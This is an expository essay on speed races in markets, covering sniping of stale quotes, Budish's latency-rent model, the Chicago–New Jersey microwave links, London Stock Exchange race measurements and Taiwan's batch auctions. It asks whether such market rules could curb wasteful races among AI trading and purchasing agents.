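# Market rules against speed races among AI agents

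## How a race for speed arises in a market

Many markets give a trade to whoever asks for it first, so traders spend money on speed where being early is profitable. When the traders are computer programs that react to one another in fractions of a second, prices can fall a long way before any person has looked at them. Since the 2000s, stock exchanges and regulators have tried several kinds of rules against both problems.

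The same problems now arise for AI agents. An AI agent is software built on a learned model that searches, negotiates, buys or trades for a person or firm, called its principal, without the principal approving each step. The question is whether market rules can stop competing agents from wasting resources on being first, or from causing a collapse together. Good agents alone may not be enough. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, points out that it can be rational for every consumer and firm to adopt an agent, yet the overall outcome can still be poor. Speed races among traders fit that pattern, and they are much older than AI agents.

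### A stale offer

Most stock exchanges run a continuous order book. Traders post standing offers to buy or sell, and the exchange processes incoming orders one at a time as they arrive, best price first and earliest first among equal prices. Take a small book for a share that everyone agrees is worth $10.00:

| Offer | Price | Shares | Posted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.15 | 300 | a pension fund |
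| Sell | $10.01 | 100 | Firm A |
| Buy | $9.99 | 100 | Firm A |
| Buy | $9.90 | 200 | a private investor |

Firm A is a liquidity provider, a trader who posts standing offers to buy and sell and earns the gap between them, called the spread. If one investor buys 100 shares from A and another sells 100 to A, the firm keeps $2. The firm doesn't need an opinion about the company to do this. Investors can trade without waiting for a partner.

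Now a public announcement makes the share worth $10.10. Firms A, B and C all receive it at the same instant. A's offer to sell at $10.01 has become nine cents too cheap, so A sends a message to cancel it and post new prices. B and C send orders to buy at $10.01. The exchange takes the three messages in turn. If A's arrives first, A loses nothing. If B's arrives first, B pays $1,001 for shares worth $1,010, and A is $9 poorer. (The pension fund's offer at $10.15 is safe, since it is still above what the share is worth.)

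B's trade is an example of sniping, which means trading against a standing offer after news has made its price wrong and before its owner can cancel it. The outcome depended only on latency, the delay between an event and a trader's response reaching the market. B's $9 is a latency rent, a profit earned only by reacting sooner than others to information that everyone receives.

Even with equal equipment, A loses two times in three, because its one message to cancel competes with two messages to buy. The economist Eric Budish works through this sequence step by step in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (2023) and shows that with N firms the chance of a loss is (N−1)/N. He accepts profits from private information but argues that public information should get into prices for free.

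### Who pays

A liquidity provider who expects sniping will set a wider spread to compensate. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) modelled the size of this increase in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. In their model, investors arrive at random to buy or sell one unit, public news moves the value at random, and trading firms choose between posting offers and sniping. Since every firm can do either, the two must be equally profitable.

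Write L for the sniping profit that news creates per minute. The liquidity provider earns half the spread, s/2, from each investor and loses a fraction (N−1)/N of L. Each sniper expects L/N. Setting the two equal gives

λ_invest · s/2 = L = λ_jump · Pr(J > s/2) · E(J − s/2 | J > s/2)

where λ_invest is the rate at which investors arrive, λ_jump the rate at which news arrives, and J the size of the price move. The last two factors are the chance that a move exceeds the half-spread, and the average excess when it does.

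The small order book above satisfies this equation if nine investors arrive each minute, each trading 100 shares, and news moves the value by ten cents once a minute. The investors pay a half-spread of one cent a share, or $9 a minute. The news creates a sniping profit of nine cents a share, also $9. Firm A collects $9 from investors, loses $6 on average to snipers and keeps $3, while B and C expect $3 each. The three firms share $9 a minute, all of it from investors. If fast equipment costs each firm $3 a minute, they have no profit left. If it costs less, another firm has reason to join.

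To favour cheap trading, Budish and his co-authors assume that no trader has private information and that holding shares carries no cost or risk. Without sniping, competition should then drive the spread to zero, so any spread in the model comes from sniping alone. Real spreads have other causes too, so the model shows that sniping adds a cost but not how large that cost is. Budish puts yearly spending on the race in actual markets in the billions of dollars.

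### Two firms that would both rather be slow

Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey that runs from trading floors to AI agents, lays the race out as a prisoner's dilemma: a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. Some invented numbers make it concrete. Suppose the latency rents in a market come to $10 million a year and a faster connection costs $3 million a year. Two equally fast firms split the rents. If only one is fast, it takes everything. Yearly profits in millions, with your firm's first, are:

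| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| You stay slow | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| You buy speed | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Buying speed raises your profit from $5 million to $7 million if the rival stays slow, and from $0 to $2 million if the rival also buys speed. Buying is therefore more profitable whatever the rival does, and the rival reasons the same way. You both buy, spending $6 million between you without gaining an advantage over each other, and each end with $2 million instead of the $5 million you would have had if both had stayed slow.

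With these payoffs, the race starts whenever the connection costs less than $5 million, half the prize. A third firm would also have reason to join, because with equal speed it would earn a third of the $10 million, slightly more than the connection's $3 million cost. The three would then be spending $9 million a year to divide $10 million. When someone sells an even faster connection, all of them face the choice again.

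An agreement among the firms to stay slow would not hold, because each firm would gain $2 million by breaking it and a newcomer would not have signed it. Some firm will pay to arrive sooner as long as arrival time decides who gets the trade.

### Changing the rules of the game

Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies which rules of the game are best for attaining a given objective, according to the Nobel Prize website's page *Mechanism design theory*. The players remain self-interested, and the designer looks for rules under which their self-interest produces a good result.

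Leonid Hurwicz, who began the field, defined a mechanism as a game, according to *Popular information*, the same website's longer introduction. Participants send messages, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. This definition fits an exchange well, with orders and cancellations as the messages. A continuous order book assigns the stale offer to whoever's message arrived first. A frequent batch auction, which collects orders over a short interval and clears them together at one price, can assign a different outcome to the same messages.

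A 1993 experiment by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder, which Aldridge recalls, gives some reason to expect a lot from market rules. It used "zero-intelligence" traders, programs that bid at random but could not trade at a loss. Their markets realised nearly as much of the possible gains from trade as markets of human traders did. Random traders without that constraint did much worse. But AI agents, unlike these programs, might buy faster connections and study the rules for weaknesses.

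Market rules also have limits that better design cannot remove. *Popular information* describes Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who may want to buy it. Neither knows how much the piano is worth to the other. Erika gains by overstating its value to her and Peter by understating its value to him, so some sales that would have benefited both never happen. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary trading rule avoids this problem without an outside subsidy. A designer of market rules usually has to choose which loss to accept, and a rule that prevents speed races will have drawbacks too.

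### Knowing something useful and knowing it early

Whether rules against speed races are worthwhile depends on what benefits speed brought. The standard analysis comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), which distinguishes discovery from foreknowledge. Discovery means finding out something that would otherwise have stayed unknown, such as whether a certain alloy is possible. Foreknowledge means learning early what everyone will eventually learn, such as tomorrow's weather.

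His example is an economy with one good, corn. Everyone has 100 units now and will receive 200 next year if the weather is good or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim that pays one unit in good weather costs 0.3 units of present corn, and a claim that pays one unit in bad weather costs 0.5.

Suppose one person secretly learns that the weather will be good. He alone knows that his claims to 80 units of bad-weather corn are worthless, and he sells them for 40 units of present corn. He uses that corn to buy claims to another 133 units of good-weather corn. The harvest is no larger, so his gain is other people's loss. If everyone had learned the news together, prices would have adjusted at once and each person would have kept what he had. Hirshleifer concludes that this community should pay nothing for the forecast, although any one member would pay a lot to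 be the only one who has it.

A public forecast becomes valuable once people can produce corn. Suppose each person can plant one unit of present corn, choosing either a crop that yields 25 units in good weather or one that yields 24 in bad. A public forecast lets everyone plant for the right weather, but a secret forecast still has no value. At the old prices, the bad-weather crop sells for 12 units of present corn and the good-weather crop for 7.5, so a person who secretly knows that the weather will be good still plants for bad weather and sells the claims to that crop before anyone finds out.

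Speed has social value when news reaches people early enough to change what they make, buy or repair, and that improvement is worth more than the cost of getting the news sooner. A frost warning the evening before meets this standard, but B's purchase from A does not, because no company changes an investment plan when its share price moves a few microseconds sooner. Paul Samuelson had earlier imagined a trader who always hears the news one second before everyone else. In Paul Krugman's retelling, quoted by Econlib (2013), the social value of that second would be minimal, but the private reward could be huge.

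In *The Value of Information in Impersonal and Personal Markets*, Jaffe and Rubinstein accept much of Hirshleifer's result but argue that spreading existing private information has social value, even in an economy that only exchanges goods. This argument is a weak defence of snipers in the order-book example, because the news was already public and A's own cancellation would have corrected the price as soon as a sniper's trade would.

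Joseph Stiglitz argues in *Tapping the Brakes* (2014) that fast traders who extract information from the pattern of other people's orders take profits from those who paid to study real companies. This discourages such research, and prices may then reflect the underlying businesses less well. The argument is theoretical and doesn't apply to all automation. Early studies that Aldridge cites found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative, but the benefit of the last few microseconds of speed is doubtful.

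The distinction also applies fairly well to AI agents. An agent that finds its principal a suitable flat in an hour instead of a week has done something useful. If it beats another agent to the same flat by a tenth of a second, that only changes who gets the flat.

### Waste and instability

The race wastes equipment, communication links and the work of skilled engineers, and it widens spreads. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025), a paper on blockchains, adds that it can clog a trading system with duplicate orders. These losses build up on ordinary days and attract little attention.

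Instability is a separate harm with a different cause. If A's program in the order book example detects unusual selling and withdraws its offer to buy at $9.99, the best remaining offer is the private investor's, at $9.90. The next person to sell gets nine cents less, though nothing has happened to the company. Other programs may treat that fall as news and sell, or withdraw their own offers, and the next sale is at a still lower price. In a flash crash, a price falls in this way and recovers within minutes. According to the research that Aldridge summarises, high-frequency traders did not trigger the flash crash of May 2010, but they amplified it as liquidity vanished.

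Sniping and crashes are connected, because liquidity providers cancel quotes quickly to avoid being sniped, and the order book empties when they all cancel at once. Still, a remedy for one can fail to address the other. A batch auction removes the reward for arriving a microsecond sooner, but it can't supply buyers if every program sells in the same interval. A trading halt may interrupt a crash, but it doesn't prevent sniping when the market is calm. Crashes may be the harder problem for AI agents, because agents that share models, data or rules (correlated agents) can act alike at the same moment even if none of them has spent anything on speed.

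The longest record of rules against these harms comes from trading algorithms on stock and futures exchanges, which follow strategies their owners set in advance. Bots later began similar races on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers of transactions. There, whoever assembles the next block of transactions also decides their order. Exchange traders keep their spending on speed private, which makes it hard to check whether a new rule reduces it, so *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* turns to blockchains. The evidence on AI agents is much thinner and consists mostly of experiments and proposals from 2025 and 2026. Unlike the older programs, adaptive AI agents may learn for themselves to race, delay or withdraw liquidity, depending on what the market's rules reward (*Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment*, 2026).

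## The race to trade first in Chicago, New York and London

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange runs the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Traders buy and sell SPY, a fund that follows the same index, on exchanges in New Jersey, where the New York share market's computers are now. The price usually moves first in Chicago, so whoever gets news of a move to New Jersey soonest can trade against offers for SPY that still carry the old price.

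### Three milliseconds for half a billion dollars

Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, compared records from both markets for 558 trading days between April 2010 and August 2012. Each time the future's price changed in Chicago, they measured how long the fund's order book in New Jersey took to react. On a typical day in February 2012, traders in New Jersey responded to a price rise during the seventh millisecond after it, removing about 400 shares from the offers to sell and adding about 400 to the offers to buy.

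Over those two years the journey became about three milliseconds shorter:

| Route from Chicago to New Jersey | One-way time, milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Best fibre-optic route, April 2010 | 7.25 to 7.95 |
| Spread Networks cable, August 2010 | 6.65 |
| Microwave networks, 2011 and 2012 | 4.2 to 5.2 |
| Limit set by the speed of light | 3.93 |

Spread Networks was a private company that laid an 825-mile cable along a shorter route than any before it, at a cost that media reports put at about $300 million. Budish gives the saving as three milliseconds for the round trip, which people in the industry called an eternity. (The timings in the table imply slightly less.)

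The cable's lead lasted only months. From about March 2011 the reaction times in New Jersey began to fall again, as trading firms put up chains of microwave towers. Signals travel nearly a third slower through a cable's glass than through air, and a chain of towers can follow a straighter line than a cable. AT&T had carried telephone calls and television from New York to Chicago by microwave since 1949. But a route between the two markets needs 20 or more towers, and most radios on sale in 2010 delayed each message by tens or even thousands of microseconds (millionths of a second) at every tower, so traders needed radios with almost no delay.

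Laughlin and colleagues estimated that about 20 firms were building or running such links, at around $8 million each. Including the cable and five years of running costs, they estimated that the three-millisecond gain cost more than $500 million in total. There was little left to gain on this route. Budish recalls a joke from the time that the next step would be a tunnel, to avoid the curve of the earth. Laughlin and colleagues had calculated that sending a signal through the earth would save about three microseconds.

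In November 2017 the telecommunications company Zayo agreed to buy Spread Networks for $127 million, according to BizWest's *Zayo Group makes fiber acquisition 127 million* (2017). That is well under half of what the cable had reportedly cost, though the difference doesn't exactly measure waste, because the owners had already collected seven years of fees. Customers were using fewer than a quarter of the cable's 432 fibres, and Zayo hoped to sell the rest to media and cloud companies, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Zayo to acquire Spread Networks for 127 million*. The extra money had been spent on making the cable the fastest link, which it no longer was, and media and cloud companies could have used a cheaper cable along an ordinary route.

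### One index at two prices

Budish and colleagues studied what the owners of these links were racing for by comparing the prices of the future and the fund in millisecond-level records from 2005 to 2011. Over a day or an hour, the two prices move almost identically. Over a quarter of a second, one price can jump while the other doesn't move, and over a single millisecond their correlation almost disappears.

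Physics explains some of this, because news cannot travel from Illinois to New Jersey in less than 3.93 milliseconds. Even two prices that followed each other perfectly would look unrelated if you compared them one millisecond at a time. The delay also gives fast traders a chance to profit. Suppose the future rises by the equivalent of ten cents per share of the fund, while someone in New Jersey still offers the fund at the old price. A trader who is quick enough can buy the fund, sell the future, and keep the ten cents minus trading costs, without having an opinion about any of the 500 companies. Three milliseconds also don't matter for learning about the companies. As Budish points out, a firm reports its earnings about once every eight billion milliseconds, usually after the market has closed.

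Competition cut the median duration of an opportunity from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit from each one hardly changed, even though economists normally expect competition to shrink a profit this easy. The number of opportunities rose and fell with the volatility of the market, and faster rivals made each one harder to catch without making them rarer.

Budish and colleagues put the value of this one trade at about $75 million a year. The cables and towers cost roughly $100 million a year if the $500 million is spread over five years, so this trade alone would not have paid for them. But news from Chicago is useful in hundreds of similar trades, because the same future also moves with other index funds and with the 500 shares themselves. Budish and colleagues also list similar pairs in government bonds, currencies, gold and oil.

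The same share trades on many American exchanges, so a price change on one also sets off a race to trade against the stale offers on all the others. Traders race to react to company announcements and central bank decisions too. They also race to post offers, because exchanges set a minimum price step, called a tick. When nobody can improve on the best price by less than a tick, the firm that posts first at that price gets the first customer.

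High-frequency trading became less lucrative in these years. One analyst cited by Laughlin and colleagues put the industry's revenue at $7.2 billion in 2009 and $1.8 billion in 2012. Profit per opportunity could still have been steady, because the number of shares traded each day roughly halved over the same period, and the industry also earns money in other ways.

### Why competition leaves the prize alone

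Budish and colleagues' model explains this pattern. The spread equation in the example of Firm A comes from this model, and adding the cost of speed shows why neither the number of firms nor the price of speed affects the result.

As before, investors arrive at a rate of λ_invest per minute, and one firm quotes while the other N − 1 wait to snipe. Each of the N firms now also pays c per minute for fast equipment. Write L(s) for the sniping profit that news creates per minute, since it depends on the spread s. The expected profits per minute are then

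quoting: λ_invest · s/2 − L(s) · (N − 1)/N − c

sniping: L(s)/N − c

If quoting paid better, a sniper would start to quote at a slightly narrower spread. If sniping paid better, the quoting firm would stop and join the snipers. The two profits are therefore equal, and cancelling terms leaves the earlier equation:

λ_invest · s/2 = L(s)

The left side of the equation grows as the spread widens and the right side shrinks, so only one spread satisfies it. Neither N nor c appears in the equation.

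The cost of speed determines how many firms take part. New firms buy equipment as long as L(s)/N is greater than c, and they stop when the two are equal. That gives

N · c = L(s) = λ_invest · s/2

The firms' total spending on speed (the first term) equals both the sniping rent (the middle term) and the amount investors pay through the spread (the last term).

In the order-book example, the rents were $9 a minute, and equipment cost $3 a minute, which left room for three firms. If the price of equipment falls to $1 a minute, investors don't benefit, because six more firms join. The quoting firm still collects $9 a minute from investors, loses eight ninths of the $9 at stake to snipers, and spends the remaining $1 on equipment. The eight snipers each expect $1 and spend $1. Total spending is still $9, and investors still pay a half-spread of one cent.

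Faster equipment doesn't change the prize either. Suppose someone sells a link that halves every firm's reaction time. A firm without it would never win another race, so every firm buys it or leaves. Races then take half as long, but each winner earns the same as before. This happened with the future and the fund between 2005 and 2011.

What does change the prize is the amount of news and the number of investors. If h is the half-spread in cents, the equation for the example reads 9h = 10 − h, and changing the numbers in it gives other spreads:

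| Investors per minute | Ten-cent moves per minute | Half-spread | Rents per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 cent | $9.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 cents | $8.00 |
| 9 | 3 | 2.5 cents | $22.50 |

With fewer investors, each has to pay more to cover nearly the same losses. More news is worse for everyone except the firms that sell equipment.

The equality between rents and spending depends on free entry, which real markets may not have much of. If only a handful of firms have the engineers and connections to compete, they can keep part of the rents as profit. Some of the spending also goes on fees to exchanges for faster connections and data, which gives exchanges a reason to keep selling speed. The spread costs an investor the same whether it pays for a microwave tower, an exchange's fee or a trading firm's profit. But society loses more from the tower, which uses up labour and materials, than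 from the fee or the profit, which mostly move money from one owner to another.

### Finding the losers of a race

The $75 million estimate covers one trade that researchers knew how to look for. Measuring every race in a market is harder because ordinary market data include only the winners. If Firm B buys A's stale offer, the data show the trade but not C's attempt to buy the same shares or A's attempt to cancel, since neither message changed the order book. Researchers using these data therefore can't distinguish the trade from one that nobody else wanted.

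Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this problem with the help of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which used its legal powers to obtain the full message traffic of the London Stock Exchange. The data cover the shares in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days between August and October 2015, and contain about 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's replies to traders who came too late. A single clock timestamped each message at the outer edge of the exchange's network, the point after which a trader can do nothing more to speed it up.

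The researchers count a group of messages as a race if it meets four conditions. At least two participants must act on the same share at the same price and on the same side of the market. The messages must include an attempt to trade and either an attempt to cancel or another attempt to trade. At least one message must succeed and at least one must fail. All of this must happen at the same time.

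The last condition is hard to apply literally, because no two messages arrive at exactly the same time if the clock is precise enough. The researchers therefore checked whether the later message could have been a reaction to the earlier one. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed at least another 29 to respond. If a second order arrives 40 microseconds after the first, its sender cannot have known about the first, so both were probably responding to the same news. An order that arrives 400 microseconds later may be a reaction to the first trade, and the pair usually doesn't count as a race. The researchers calculated the cutoff separately for each case and capped it at 500 microseconds.

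By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Almost none were coincidences. If relevant messages arrived independently at their average rate, two would arrive within 500 microseconds of each other on the same side of the market only three or four times a day.

The winner of a race most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median gap was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived first lost because the exchange's own computers took slightly longer to pass it on. All the races in an average FTSE 100 share added up to 0.043 seconds of the trading day, yet 22% of the trading volume took place in them.

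Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses, which fits the idea that a few firms with similar equipment take turns winning. In the basic model, the quoting firm races to cancel, but the average race in London contained about three attempts to trade and only 0.4 attempts to cancel. Firms outside the top six posted 58% of the offers that traders took in races, and they rarely tried to cancel in time.

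Aquilina and colleagues show that a small extension of the model covers this case. A slow firm that quotes spends nothing on speed and loses every race. In the example above, it collects $9 a minute from investors and loses all of it to snipers, so it breaks even at the same half-spread of one cent, and investors pay as much as before. But the fast firms can now concentrate on sniping. Four of the top six in London mostly did, taking about five times as much in races as they supplied.

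### Two pounds at a time

The average race was worth only about half a tick per share, or about £2 in total, based on the difference between the price in the race and the middle of the market ten seconds later. Total race profits were 0.42 basis points (hundredths of one percent) of the value of all trading, or about £42,000 for every £1 billion traded.

To estimate what investors would save if sniping stopped, the researchers had to allow for traders with private information, whom the basic model leaves out. Liquidity providers need a spread to cover losses to these traders under any rules, so ending sniping would remove only the losses from public news. Race profits equaled 0.53 basis points of the trading outside races. People trading outside races paid a little over three basis points, measured from the midpoint between the bid and ask prices, so the estimated saving is about 17% of that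 cost.

Liquidity providers' results support the idea that their losses come from sniping. Accounting for price changes in the ten seconds after each trade, they earned 0.24 basis points on trades outside races and lost 1.83 on trades within them. Even the six fastest firms lost 1.70 basis points when others took their offers in races.

The size of these figures depends heavily on what counts as the same time:

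| Window for a race | Share of volume in races | Profits relative to all trading, basis points | Saving if sniping stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Main definition | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

The widest window includes races between firms with unequal equipment, but it may also include some traders who were reacting to each other. The narrow window surely misses some real races. Every row also leaves out any firm that sent no message because it could see it was already too late. The 17% is a reasonable central figure, but it isn't precise to the percentage point.

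Race profits in London rose and fell closely with trading volume, so the researchers applied the London ratio of profits to volume more widely. This gave about £60 million a year for British shares and $5 billion a year for shares worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, their central estimate was $7 billion. These estimates leave out futures, bonds, currencies and options, where races also take place. They extrapolate to the whole world from nine weeks on one exchange in 2015, although exchanges differ in equipment, fees and the number of rival venues that trade the same shares. Technology has also changed, and by 2021 there were reports of dedicated satellite links between markets on three continents. If the model is right, faster links should have shortened the races without making them less profitable, but the London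 data are too old to confirm that.

Aquilina and colleagues begin by quoting the writer Michael Lewis, who called the market rigged, and a lobbyist for high-frequency traders, who called widespread latency arbitrage (another name for sniping) a myth. The study's results partly support both views. The race costs a private investor roughly 50 pence on a £10,000 share purchase, which is too little to affect retirement planning. It costs a fund that trades £10 billion a year about half a million pounds annually, with no benefit to the fund.

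### Automation made trading cheaper

There is also good evidence that algorithmic trading can lower the cost of trading. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld (2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's move to automatic quotes in 2003, which made algorithmic trading much easier. They compared shares that got the change earlier with shares that got it later. Algorithmic trading increased and spreads narrowed, especially for large companies. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from human to electronic trading has, on the whole, clearly lowered the cost of trading.

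The two findings can both be right because they make different comparisons. Hendershott and his co-authors compared markets with more and less automation. Aquilina and colleagues compared an automated market with the same market minus the sniping. Suppose investors paid ten basis points (an invented figure) when people on trading floors did the work, and computers brought this down to 3.2. Automation has then saved them 6.8. If the race accounts for about half a basis point of what remains, investors would pay about 2.7 in a market with equally good computers and no sniping.

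The timing also suggests that the benefits of automation did not depend on the later race. Most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, according to the studies that Aquilina and colleagues review, and Spread Networks did not open its cable until 2010. By then a computer could update a price far faster than any person, and the new money went into beating other computers.

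Investors might not get the full 17% back under different rules. The estimate assumes that competition would make liquidity providers pass on every pound they no longer lose to snipers, and that a new rule would cause no losses of its own. Testing the estimate would require a market to change its rules, for example by adopting the frequent batch auctions that Budish and colleagues recommend.

### What the model assumes about traders

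Everyone in the model learns the exact new value from the same public signal at the same moment. Real signals are less reliable. In London, the winner had lost money one second later in 22% of races, and ten seconds later in 29%. The firms were evidently trading on news that was usually right, which still makes a race worthwhile but requires some judgement.

That element could be larger for AI agents. Two agents that read the same company announcement may disagree about what it is worth, and some of the profit then goes to the agent that interprets it better rather than the faster one. If both run on the same model, they are more likely to agree, and the profit again depends on whose message arrives first.

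The model also assumes that firms never leave and always stand ready to quote or snipe. This is convenient for studying the spread on an ordinary day, but it rules out all of them withdrawing at once, so the model can't explain a flash crash. Investors in the model arrive at the same rate however wide the spread is, although real investors might trade less or go elsewhere.

Finally, the only cost of speed in the model is money. The programs that race in London follow fixed strategies, and a better cable doesn't make their decisions worse. An AI agent may be able to act earlier more cheaply, by spending less time reasoning. If a market rewards that, the agent's principal could lose from worse decisions as well as from wider spreads, and the equation N · c = L(s) would not count the loss from worse decisions.

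## Frequent batch auctions and the evidence from Taiwan

A frequent batch auction treats all orders that arrive within a short interval as simultaneous. *A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate* (Budish, 2015) suggests intervals of 10 or 100 milliseconds, which are long for a computer but too short for an investor to notice. The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran batch auctions all day, at much longer intervals, until it switched to a continuous order book in March 2020. No other large market still ran batch auctions all day by then, which is why much of the debate about batching is about Taiwan.

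### How the auction sets a price

During an interval, traders send in offers to buy and sell, which they can freely change or withdraw. The exchange keeps these messages secret. When the interval ends, it adds up how many shares buyers want and sellers offer at each possible price. If supply and demand meet, all trades take place at the price where they meet. If there are too many orders to fill at that price, the exchange first fills those left over from earlier intervals, then divides the remaining shares among the new orders in proportion to their size. After the auction, the exchange publishes the unfilled orders and carries them over to the next one.

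In most 100-millisecond intervals, nobody trades. If one investor wants to buy a few shares, she pays the lowest standing offer, as she would in a continuous order book. Batch auctions differ from continuous trading when news arrives and many programs respond at once.

Take the earlier example, in which a share is worth $10.00 and Firm A offers 100 shares at $10.01. News raises the value to $10.10 when an interval of 100 milliseconds still has 60 to run. A can withdraw its offer at any point in those 60 milliseconds, so it doesn't matter if B and C are a few microseconds quicker. But suppose A's software fails and the stale offer stays in. These are the orders when the interval closes:

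| Order | Price | Shares | Sent by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.15 | 300 | the pension fund |
| Sell | $10.01 | 100 | Firm A (stale) |
| Buy | $10.10 | 100 | Firm B |
| Buy | $10.10 | 100 | Firm C |
| Buy | $9.99 | 100 | Firm A |
| Buy | $9.90 | 200 | the private investor |

The exchange counts the shares on each side:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $9.99 | 300 | 0 |
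| $10.01 | 200 | 100 |
| $10.10 | 200 | 100 |
| $10.11 | 0 | 100 |
| $10.15 | 0 | 400 |

Below $10.10, B and C want more shares than A is selling, and each would pay more to get them. Nobody would buy above $10.10, so the price is $10.10 and B and C get 50 shares each. A receives $1,010 for shares worth $1,010, so it loses nothing by failing to cancel, whereas it lost $9 in the continuous order book.

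B and C bid this much because each has to beat the other. If B bid $10.05, C could bid $10.06 and take all 100 shares, so B would do better to bid $10.07, and so on until there is almost no profit left. With a price step of one cent, they might both stop at $10.09 and share the last dollar. In a continuous order book, B doesn't have to outbid C, because C's message arrives too late. The auction removes most of the profit only if at least two snipers react in time. If B were the only one, it could bid $10.01 and keep the whole $9.

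Batching removes the latency rent because liquidity providers usually have time to cancel stale quotes, and if they don't, rival traders bid the price up to the new value.

### News in the last microseconds

Speed still matters for news that arrives just before an interval closes. Suppose B needs 50 microseconds to react and A needs 150. If the news comes more than 150 microseconds before the close, A can cancel. If it comes in the last 50, nobody can do anything. Only in the 100 microseconds in between can B act while A can't. This window is the same size however long the interval is, so if news is equally likely at any moment,

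share of news that B can exploit = difference in reaction times / length of the interval

Sniping in the example was worth about $9 a minute, which gives the following values for B's advantage:

| Interval | Share of news B can exploit | Worth to B per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 10% | 90 cents |
| 10 milliseconds | 1% | 9 cents |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.1% | 0.9 cents |
| 5 seconds | 0.002% | 0.02 cents |

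Fast equipment cost $3 a minute, so B would not buy it in any of these markets. The equipment would earn back its cost only if the batch interval were shorter than about a third of a millisecond. If C bought the same equipment, the two would bid against each other and lose even this remaining gain.

The same formula suggests that auctions among AI agents may need much longer intervals. If one agent needs two seconds longer than another to reason about an announcement, an interval of 100 milliseconds leaves the faster agent with nearly all of its advantage. Reducing the share to 1% would take an interval of 200 seconds. A trader who needs to hedge a position could not wait that long, though people looking for a flat easily could.

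### Taiwan shortens its auctions

An investor who arrives at a random moment waits half an interval on average. Taiwan's experience gives some idea of what that wait costs. In early 2010 its exchange held an auction in each share roughly every 25 seconds. It cut the interval to 20 seconds in May 2010, to 15 in July 2013, to 10 in February 2014 and to 5 in December 2014. Twu and Wang (2017), in *Call Auction Frequency and Market Quality*, compared the six months before and after each cut for between 80 and 89 of the largest companies. (Tseng (2024), in *Order Choices, Order Execution Quality, and Trading Volume*, describes the July 2013 cut as one from 25 seconds to 20, so there is some doubt about the earlier intervals.)

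Each cut applied to all shares at once, which left no comparison group. Twu and Wang instead adjusted for overnight price moves, the exchange rate and Taiwan's index future, which traded continuously throughout. They then scored each interval on three qualities. Efficiency here means that past price changes don't help to predict the next ones, liquidity that trading moves the price little, and stability that prices swing less during the day relative to their overnight moves. Higher scores are better, and the unit is one standard deviation:

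| Interval in seconds | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.052 | 0.049 | −0.051 | −0.047 | 0.007 |
| Liquidity | −0.029 | −0.039 | −0.048 | 0.027 | 0.101 |
| Stability | −0.077 | −0.037 | −0.002 | 0.074 | 0.022 |
| Sum | −0.054 | −0.027 | −0.101 | 0.053 | 0.130 |

Five seconds ranked best overall under two different sets of measures, but the differences are small and the ranking arbitrarily gives the three qualities equal weight. Efficiency didn't improve. The clearest gain was in liquidity, where the net price change for a given value of trading fell by almost 40%.

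Traders also behaved differently when auctions came more often. The share of auctions that produced a trade fell from about 80% at 25-second intervals to 37% at 5-second intervals, although the number of trades per day rose from about 510 to 1,230. Traders have less reason to trade everything at once when the next auction is five seconds away, and the average trade shrank from around 70,000 shares at 20-second intervals to 26,000 at 5-second intervals.

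None of these cuts could have revived a race over microseconds, because a tiny speed advantage is worth almost nothing whether auctions run every 5 seconds or every 25. The study therefore shows the benefit of a shorter wait, but not what happens when batching ends.

### The switch of March 2020

On 23 March 2020 the exchange moved to continuous trading and kept auctions only for the open and the close. The exchange explained in its newsletter, the Taiwan Monthly, that the major capital markets all traded continuously and that it expected the change to improve efficiency and transparency. On the same day it also introduced new order types and changed its rule for pausing trading in a share after a sharp price move. Global markets were collapsing that month because of the pandemic, so a simple before-and-after comparison would not isolate the effect of continuous trading.

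Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, dealt with this by pairing Taiwan's 100 largest companies with similar ones in South Korea, which had a comparable pandemic and no change of trading system. They compared November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020, leaving out the worst months. Relative to Korea, these things changed in Taiwan:

| Measure | Change after the switch |
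|---|---|
| Price impact | +36.4% |
| Realized spread | −10.9% |
| Effective spread, the cost investors actually pay | +5.1% |
| Quoted spread | +13.3% |
| Shares on offer at the best prices | −3.4% |
| Trading volume | +5.8% |
| Volatility | +5.4% |

Price impact is how far the price moves against the liquidity provider in the 15 seconds after a trade. It rises when better-informed or faster traders take more of the provider's offers, and economists call the resulting loss adverse selection. Budish and his co-authors' model predicts the increase in price impact. The size of the increase is also plausible, since Aquilina and colleagues estimate that sniping accounts for about 33% of all adverse selection in London.

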